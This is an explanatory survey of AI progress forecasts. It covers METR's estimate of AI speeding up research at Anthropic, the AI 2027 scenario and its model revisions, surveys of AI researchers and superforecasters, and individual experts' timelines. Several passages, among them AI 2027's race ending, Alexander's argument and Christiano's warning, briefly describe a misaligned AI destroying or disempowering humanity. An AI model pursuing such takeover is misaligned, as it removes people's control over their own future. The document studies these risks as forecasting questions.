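If the pace of software progress has doubled, labour must have sped up 3.5 times if research compute stayed on trend, but only twofold if research compute also rose to twice its trend level. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration if Anthropic increased research compute in proportion to the help its researchers got from AI.

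He also uses the formula to test the staff's estimates. If AI makes researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them, or 91% of its compute for experiments, to losing its best models. The table extends the calculation to other speed-ups. It assumes that doubling researchers' speed is worth as much as quadrupling their number, because large teams duplicate work. This assumption reproduces Tadepalli's numbers.

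| Speed-up of labour from AI | Researchers the company would give up to keep AI | Experimental compute it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 41% | 27% |
| 2 times | 75% | 57% |
| 4 times | 94% | 82% |
| 7 times | 98% | 91% |
| 12 times | 99% | 95% |

Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would accept the trades in the lower rows. The median answers in OpenAI's survey, 40% of staff or 30% of compute, match the top row. In Greenblatt's model, a speed-up of 1.3 would make overall progress only 10% to 12% faster. However, OpenAI asked what its researchers would give up to use the newest models rather than an older one, GPT-5.2. The speed-up compared with working without AI must be larger than 1.3, and Tadepalli expects it to be somewhat higher.

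The argument about experimental compute is also weak because Tadepalli has no figures for what Anthropic did and relies on what it had reason to do. METR considered compute for experiments when it looked for bottlenecks, so its estimate of 80% may already account for any increase. And if Anthropic ran more experiments because AI had made each researcher more productive, AI was still part of the cause.

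For a forecast, though, it matters which input caused the acceleration, because an acceleration that depends on extra chips can continue only as long as the chip supply keeps up. Kaplan's account partly supports this objection, since Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research while crediting algorithms with most of the progress.

### One company's record

Anthropic's record is fairly strong evidence that one company has sped up on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but weaker evidence that AI was the main cause, because the numbers METR found persuasive are mostly secret. Some people who had expected much less also found the record persuasive. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and now says this was seriously wrong.

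Other companies don't obviously show the same pattern. Tadepalli points out that Google DeepMind's newest Gemini models have closed much of the gap with Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models, even though its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like what METR describes at Anthropic. If better internal models were now the main source of progress, a lagging company should have fallen further behind. But DeepMind may still lag in its unreleased models, as Tadepalli concedes, or it may have caught up by spending more on chips, and outsiders can't easily test either possibility.

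Data on how fast Anthropic's compute for experiments has grown since October 2025, compared with the years before, would settle much of the argument about causes. If growth stayed on trend, Tadepalli's second objection fails, but if it was much faster, METR's 80% figure is probably too high.

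## A dated scenario and its revisions: AI 2027

The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic resembles one in *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its models gradually take over AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more readable. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read it.

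Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, each time asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then threw that version away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

### From coding agents to superintelligence

1. **Mid-2025.** AI agents that can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet are unreliable, and few people use them. Specialised coding agents are starting to change programming.
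2. **Early 2026.** OpenBrain uses its own model, Agent-1, for research. Its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI.
3. **January 2027.** Agent-2 triples the pace. It is almost as good as the best people at building experiments, but its research taste only matches that of a scientist at OpenBrain's 25th percentile.
4. **February 2027.** China steals Agent-2.
5. **March 2027.** Agent-3 is a superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at 30 times human speed.
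6. **After March 2027.** OpenBrain uses this workforce to build training exercises that teach research taste. AI passes human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028, according to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

The fifth step is less extreme than it looks. Agent-3 gives OpenBrain the equivalent of 1.5 million top programmers, yet algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of research become bottlenecks. AI 2027 also attributes only about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to computing power. If progress from computing power continues at its old pace, making algorithmic progress 50% faster makes overall progress 25% faster.

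The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the US and China cut corners on safety as they compete, and AI destroys humanity. The authors wrote this ending first. They added the "slowdown" ending, which starts from roughly the same premises, because they also wanted to describe a more hopeful outcome.

Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that the danger comes some time after superintelligence, because a misaligned AI would still need people until it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. That could happen as early as 2030. If the AI is aligned, power by default goes to a few dozen technology executives and US officials. Alexander expects this group to be too divided for outright dictatorship, but he still calls the result technofeudalism.

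### What a story adds to a probability

AI 2027 shows how AI progress and security interact. In the story, OpenBrain has the security of an ordinary fast-growing company with about 3,000 staff, and China gains more by stealing its models as they get better at research. A forecaster who considered progress and security separately could easily miss this. A government also couldn't learn from a 20% chance of AGI by some date whether somebody is likely to steal the system first. AI 2027 compares the exercise to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan.

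But each added detail makes a story less likely to come true. If a superhuman coder has a 15% chance of arriving by March 2027, and in that case China has a 30% chance of having stolen an earlier model the month before, the chance of both is 4.5%. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be right, but that a specific hypothesis can be worth working out even if it is unlikely.

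Readers often find a scenario more believable when it has more detail, even though adding events can't make it more probable. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave a probability more than three times as high, although an invasion is only one of many ways that relations could break down. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine. *AI 2027* may affect readers in the same way, because it gives a reason for nearly everything that happens in it.

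Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast. The chance that events would also happen as the story describes must be far lower.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the calculations behind the scenario with a new model. The model has three stages, and the group runs many simulations of it, each with different values for the uncertain inputs.

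**Automating coding.** The model extends METR's trend in time horizons to the horizon an automated coder would need. It projects the trend against effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) rather than calendar time, so the date moves later if companies buy chips more slowly and earlier if AI speeds up research. Most of the simulations also assume that each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last.

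**Automating research taste.** The second stage estimates how long AI then takes to match the best human researcher's taste. That time depends on how good AI's taste already is, how fast it improves, and how much extra coding helps before the company runs short of computing power for experiments.

**Takeoff.** AI now does all the research. The main question is whether improvements in taste alone can make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last, even though good ideas become harder to find. With the middle value of every input, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. But doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% each one takes at most about 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took three months, five doublings would take 22 months in the middle case and eight months at the 70% rate. More chips and better coding also speed up research,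 so AI can still reach superintelligence when better taste alone doesn't make doublings faster.

The authors say that data supports only some of the inputs and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". METR measured the time horizons, and records show how computing power has grown. The authors estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. But nobody has measured the horizon that an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. If horizons double every four months, AI would reach the second about three and a half years after the first.

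The assumption that doublings get easier matters even more. When Kokotajlo replaced it with steady exponential growth and changed nothing else, the forecast date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. With steady exponential growth at the faster rate of recent years, the date was 2030.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

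months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months. At that rate, uplift would reach 20 in 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. If uplift was already 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April, the date becomes September 2027. If it was 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date becomes spring 2030.

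The project also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company, and Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kokotajlo guessed the key inputs for all three. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they accept that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

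### How the dates have moved

| Edition | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | End of 2030 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2032 |
| First quarter 2026 (April) | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
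| First quarter 2026 (April) | Lifland | Automated coder | About the end of 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder | Before 2030 (60% chance by January 2030) |
| November 2026 | All six authors | Superhuman AI researcher | May to November 2027 |
| November 2026 | All six authors | Top-expert-dominating AI | Around the end of 2027 (35–65% chance before 2028) |

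The superhuman coder, the milestone used in April 2025, is somewhat harder to reach than the automated coder that replaced it. Lifland's April 2026 date is approximate because the AI Futures Project reported only that it had moved about as far as Kokotajlo's. The dates from August onward assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

Most of the December 2025 shift to later dates came from correcting the old model. With middle values for the inputs, the old version could put the arrival of a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new one put it in December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that early AI would speed up research less. The old model had assumed that software would not get harder to improve, and it also contained a bug. Assuming slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, accounting for the computing power needed for experiments added another,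 and revised estimates of other inputs added the last.

Lifland had already suspected that the old model's forecasts were too early. It gave December 2028 with his inputs, but he forecast 2030 to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet. This is why the personal forecasts moved less than the model's did.

Coding agents then improved faster than the group expected, and it began moving its dates earlier. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

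The biggest change followed METR's report on Anthropic. The report's estimates imply that AI has sped up the company's progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of the model, according to Lifland and colleagues.

They responded by trying several simpler methods. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, and extending staff reports about their own productivity put it in mid-2028. They also kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027. The date was later when the simulations also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

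Discarding simulations that don't fit new evidence is reasonable if the model is basically right. But when an observation is this surprising, the model itself may be wrong, and the few simulations that survive may match the observation for the wrong reasons. The forecasters looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. Their other methods offer some protection against an error in the model, though several use the same figures from Anthropic.

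### How a revision became a "delay"

In January 2026, several news outlets reported that the group had pushed back its forecast for superintelligent AI by years. 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, put the delay at about four years, comparing the old headline year of 2027 with May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'* repeated the 2034 date from The Independent.

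These reports compare Kokotajlo's single most likely year with the output of a model run using Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI moved by between two and three years, and Lifland's median for automating coding by about as much.

The Japanese report also attributed the delay to power shortages, slow construction of data centres and a limited supply of chips. In the authors' own breakdown, slower growth in computing power and staff accounts for only about one year of the five-year delay.

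AI 2027 made this misunderstanding easy. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication, but he and his coauthors kept the story in 2027, partly because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander explained this in his announcement, but the scenario's website had no prominent note about it until November 2025. Before the January coverage, Kokotajlo also pointed out on X that their forecasts had always been later than 2027.

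### The score so far

AI 2027 is a dated scenario, so it can be compared with events. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), its authors estimated in February 2026 that progress was running at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace. By August, their estimate was 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

Kokotajlo uses about 75%. At that pace, an event 20 months into the story would take about 27 months, so the automated coder, which arrives around December 2026 in the story, would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. This method assumes that events follow the story's path at a steady fraction of its speed, which is doubtful if AI is about to start speeding up its own development.

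The story was right about several things in its first year and a half. Consumer agents stumbled, as it predicted. Observer reports that web browsers with built-in agents struggled to attract users and a trial of shopping through ChatGPT disappointed Walmart. Coding agents spread quickly in early 2026, the period the story covers in a chapter called "Coding Automation". Revenue has been higher than in the story, in which OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026.

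The chapter on mid-2026 was less accurate. In the story, China's leaders start to merge the country's AI companies and send most new chips to one giant site. The AI Futures Project sees no sign that this has happened, although China's best models seem to be about seven months behind, close to the six months in the story. OpenBrain also has better security by then than the project thinks Anthropic or OpenAI has. The largest error concerns how much the public cares about AI. The survey the project had chosen shows no increase, though it suspects the survey is a poor measure.

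The grades deserve some caution because the authors graded their own predictions. They also dropped some older predictions from the August evaluation, including those about mid-2025 benchmarks, which may account for part of the improvement since February.

In November, they concluded that the AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. That would be a reversal, since AI's contribution to research had been one of the measures furthest behind in August. The conclusion depends on METR's estimate for a single company, whereas the overall grade combines many measures. If METR's estimate is too high, much of the lead disappears.

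### Criticism of the story and the model

According to tportal, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI forecasts, compared *AI 2027* to a Netflix thriller and called it pure science-fiction nonsense. 一色 reacted similarly but more mildly, finding it close to fortune-telling. He argued that people recognise real turning points only afterward, and recommended using the story as a thought experiment.

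AI 2027 acknowledges that its task was impossible, but argues that vague claims about the future are hard to correct. Its authors offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. The near-term forecasts have held up, and a reader in 2025 would have been wrong to dismiss the chapters on coding agents as fantasy. This is weaker support for the later chapters, because the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 largely extended existing trends, and the authors warned that their uncertainty increased substantially after that.

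A more technical criticism is that the forecast depends too heavily on the assumption that doublings of the time horizon keep getting easier. If each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last, the time horizon becomes infinite on the same date whether it is 16 minutes or 16 hours today. The forecast can therefore give an early date even if current AI is quite weak.

The forecasters reply that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must eventually become infinite. That is a reason to expect the trend to bend upward eventually, but not to expect the bend to start now. They partly accepted the problem in August, when they wrote that different views about the bend could lead to vastly different predictions and that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough for an automated coder. They now give more weight to coding uplift, which has a clearer endpoint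 but is harder to measure.

The original forecast also looks much too fast on reliability. On the trend AI 2027 used in April 2025, AI could succeed 80% of the time by March 2027 on software tasks that take people years. Mythos Preview succeeded at that rate on tasks that take people about four hours. If this 80% horizon doubled every 105 days, it would reach a working year in autumn 2028. Naam argues that the scenario is even further from real work at OpenAI, where the 80% horizon is still measured in minutes, but he also calls many of the forecasters' predictions stunningly accurate.

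The last part of the model is the least certain. The model was designed to forecast AI research, and its authors call its translation into general abilities very rough. This leaves it open to Tadepalli's objection that a superhuman AI researcher might still lack the data to master other fields. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he trusted the model less on the speed of takeoff than on when it would begin. The group has since made its forecast of takeoff somewhat slower by including the time it takes to train each new AI model.

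Even some people who expect fast progress think the November update went too far. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, worries that forecasters are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility. He also thinks much of the change should have come earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster research for months. Forecasters who wait for one dramatic report before updating tend to overreact to it.

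### Estimating the effect of a delay

The group also uses its model to compare ways of slowing AI down. On November 30, Dario Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The next day, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the true effect is slightly larger. The estimate is small because the delay affects one training run while the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

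Amodei also proposed a waiting period before a company may use a much stronger new model for AI research. This would slow every round of improvement instead of just one.

| Policy | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026) found similar effects on superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, with a 14-day wait delaying it by 37 days. During each wait, researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. These results do not independently confirm Lifland's, because they come from the same group's takeoff model. That model did not predict the speed-up in November, so its ranking of the policies is probably more reliable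 than its estimates in days.

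## What experts and superforecasters expect

The dates in *AI 2027* and its updates come from a handful of people who study the question closely, and larger groups mostly expect later dates. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, asking almost the same questions each time.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

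AI Impacts invites every author it can reach to take its surveys, drawing on two conferences for the first two surveys and six venues since 2023. It asks some researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asks others the same question about every occupation. It tells both groups to consider what is feasible, not what employers will adopt. Each date in the table is the year by which the combined answers give a 50% chance that machines will have reached that point.

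| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | More than 60 years later |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the dates up to 2023, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the newest ones.

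The date by which respondents expected AI to be able to do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the year that ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, and another five years earlier by December 2024. The newest answers are two years old because AI Impacts did not publish them until September 2026. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s.

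Respondents also put a good deal of probability on early dates, which the medians don't show. In 2023, their combined answers put the chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027 at 10%.

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, and about 10% in 2024, when it sent 19,874 invitations.

### Why tasks and occupations get different dates

Although an occupation is just a set of tasks, the latest survey puts the dates for automating all tasks and all occupations 56 years apart. AI Impacts randomly assigned the questions, so the gap cannot come from a difference between the two groups of respondents. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz called the 2023 results full of contradictions.

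Grace and colleagues don't know why people give later dates for occupations than for tasks, but they suggest several causes. Only the task question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who get the occupation question first estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard case just before answering could easily lead them to give a later date. In 2023, the most common suggestions were jobs in computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field. People may also think of a task as desk work and of an occupation as including physical work, or they may ignore the instruction to estimate when machines could replace people and instead estimate when employers will replace them.

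A second wording effect is smaller but shifts the date by about 20 years. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving, and the other half for the chance that it arrives within a fixed number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers from the 2023 survey. Respondents asked for a year typically gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task within 20 years. Those asked for a probability typically gave only a 30% chance within 20 years, and 50% within 40 years. The published date of 2047 averages the two kinds of answer, and nobody knows which kind is more accurate.

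The forecast also depends on how the researchers' answers are combined. Suppose five researchers give a milestone a 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% and 90% chance of arriving by some year. The mean is about 35% and the median is 20%. AI Impacts uses the mean. Adamczewski used the median, pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same survey therefore supports a headline date of 2047 or 2073. Researchers disagree more than either date suggests, since a quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

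### The odds of an extremely bad outcome

In 2016, the median researcher surveyed for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad (for example, human extinction) and a 20% chance that it would be extremely good. AI Impacts has since added questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. On the general version of that question, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The 2024 mean was higher, at 18%, because a minority gave very high numbers. The question combines extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't show how likely researchers think either one is.

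The median may have doubled without many people changing their minds. People tend to answer in round numbers, and AI Impacts had already noted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question's wording. In 2024, 51% did across all wordings combined. Concern has probably grown, but by less than the doubled median suggests.

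The answer format can greatly change survey estimates of extinction risk. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts asks for percentages, so its results may overstate the risk that some respondents have in mind. They are still good evidence that serious concern about the danger extends beyond a few eccentrics in the field.

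News reports have recently quoted odds of about 10% for several quite different events.

| Who | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey | Extinction, or permanent disempowerment on a similar scale | None |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (more than 10%) | AI kills everyone | 10 years |
| Over 270 experts, MIT AI Risk Initiative | More than a million deaths, or losses above $100 billion, without further safeguards | 5 years |

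Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports Hubinger's estimate, and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports the MIT figure. A single very expensive cyberattack could meet the MIT definition, so someone could accept that estimate and still think extinction practically impossible. In the Scripps article, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable. This objection is fair for a bare extinction number but less so for a forecast of a million deaths in five years, which people could check.

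### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters about once a month, along with members of the public. Most of its superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament, and the others had a strong record on a public forecasting site. The questions in both were mainly about geopolitics. Panelists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), compared with about 15 minutes for AI Impacts' questionnaire.

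Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The benchmark is how well people performed in 2025. The definition is strict because the AI has to succeed in every such occupation, and an unreleased model inside Anthropic or OpenAI would not count, however capable.

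In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The condition makes these dates earlier than the experts' unconditional forecasts. Multiplying by the 80% chance that the condition holds gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

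The panel's near-term forecasts were less conservative. Experts thought AI would more likely than not complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and superforecasters said 2028. Their median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 and 3.5 hours, respectively. METR credited Claude Mythos Preview with more than three hours before the survey closed. The panel's long timelines for AGI must therefore come largely from doubts about AI progressing from software tasks to all other office work.

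Forecasts differ greatly when AGI is defined more loosely. In October, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online, describing AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said it already exists and another 44% expected it within five years, although more than half of all respondents thought it would need a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small. People who believe AGI is here and people who expect it in 2050 may closely agree about what today's models can do.

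### How much change by 2040

The institute also asked how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. The percentages are averages, and the first row is calculated by subtracting the other three from 100%.

| AI's impact by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Technology of the decade, like credit cards, or less | 30% | 34.5% |
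| Technology of the century, like electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Technology of the millennium, like agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Technology of the epoch, like the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The panel puts well over half of its probability on AI mattering about as much as electricity or agriculture. That is between the two extremes in many arguments about AI, where people often talk as if it will either disappoint or end human control. The bottom row might include an AI that cured most diseases and left people in charge, so it is not a forecast of disaster. If a panelist would put a complete loss of human control in that row, the chance they give such a loss by 2040 can be no higher than the chance they give the row. A slow loss that few people noticed might end up in a higher row, though.

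Agriculture is a standard comparison for transformative AI, so the experts' average forecast amounts to at least a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2040, higher than the median forecast of a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. This is partly because extreme answers affect an average more than a median, but many panelists may also expect AI to transform society before it can do every office job.

Experts' and superforecasters' views are changing slowly. Of the 264 who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, about three-quarters stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. The experts' average forecast rose by 0.2 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.4. Both surveys came before METR's report on Anthropic, so they don't show how the panel reacted to it.

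### A share of votes reported as a probability

*Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel in 2025, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI that writes prize-winning novels and outcompetes any software engineer. But the institute had described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked panelists what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each one was.

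The share of panelists expected to choose "rapid" is different from the probability that the rapid scenario will happen. In the same way, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 40% of the vote in a two-way race may think that candidate is almost certain to lose. One panelist might be sure that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" and the rest something slower. Another might see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could answer 23%, but only the second thinks there is a real chance that the world will obviously be in the rapid scenario.

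The institute corrected its report in December 2025 after readers complained. The report now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

Some readers also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. One of the report's authors replied that anyone who expected less could still pick "slow" as the closest match. That is true, but it means the answers do not distinguish people who expect steady progress from people who expect hardly any.

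The 2026 question about AGI also depends on a panel vote, but it avoids the mistake because panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree.

### METR's pilot study of a research speed-up

In August 2025, METR and the institute published a smaller study on whether AI would sharply accelerate AI research. They asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, how likely AI was to progress at least three times as fast as it had between 2018 and 2024 for two consecutive years before 2029.

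METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* measures progress by effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms. If it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, the total increase would have been a millionfold. The event would then require another millionfold increase within two years, or a thousandfold each year.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
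|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats people at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events for society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The superforecasters more than doubled their estimate when they imagined an AI that could do month-long research projects. METR concludes that seeing such an AI would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. Both groups thought they would learn little from an AI succeeding at day-long research tasks, since many of them already expected that by 2027.

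Even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration, experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about extreme events such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. Experts mostly thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI, and that AGI implied enormous changes in energy use. Superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to hinder such changes. People disagree in much the same way about whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon master everything else.

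There were only 18 participants, so replacing one or two of them could have changed the medians a lot. Just one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. METR calls the results suggestive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless cites the 20% and 8% figures in its discussion of automated research.

The doubled pace that METR later estimated at Anthropic would not be enough to count. The question is still open because the last qualifying period is 2027 and 2028.

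### Individual forecasts in November 2026

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who made an early case for a slow takeoff, has become one of the most alarmed. In September, Chivers (2026) quoted him in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In November, according to thezvi, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon and could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano considers the risk of a takeover that soon too large to accept, though he is not giving it as the most likely date. He wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

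Patel's timeline has also shortened considerably. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. On November 13, Patel announced that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, which is weaker evidence about fields where answers are harder to check.

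The researcher Ege Erdil, who can count as a sceptic, expects a longer wait. In a debate on November 27, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, about two years away.

Zvi Mowshowitz puts the odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly less than even. If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. The dates are uncertain partly because a small change in how fast an exponential process accelerates can shift the result by years. He therefore argues that a plan for handling superintelligence fails if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it has no fallback for a later arrival.

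All four people think superhuman AI research could plausibly arrive before 2029, so their forecasts are closer than they look. The four differ mainly in how much probability they put on later years.

### Selection, incentives and herding

Different groups of respondents disagree more about the odds of catastrophe than about when advanced AI will arrive. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups the same questions for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Their milestone was a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

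| Group | Response rate | Median date for 50% chance | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29% | 2050 | 8% |

People who attend a conference on AGI already consider AGI worth their time. They were also the most likely to respond, and made up 72 of the 170 respondents, which raised the overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 18%. Weighting each group equally would have given 14%.

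AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports on a more recent survey, which asked for forecasts of AI progress in 2025. The participants' median forecast for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. Selection may have affected this result too, because people who enter that kind of exercise for fun are unlikely to be typical of AI researchers.

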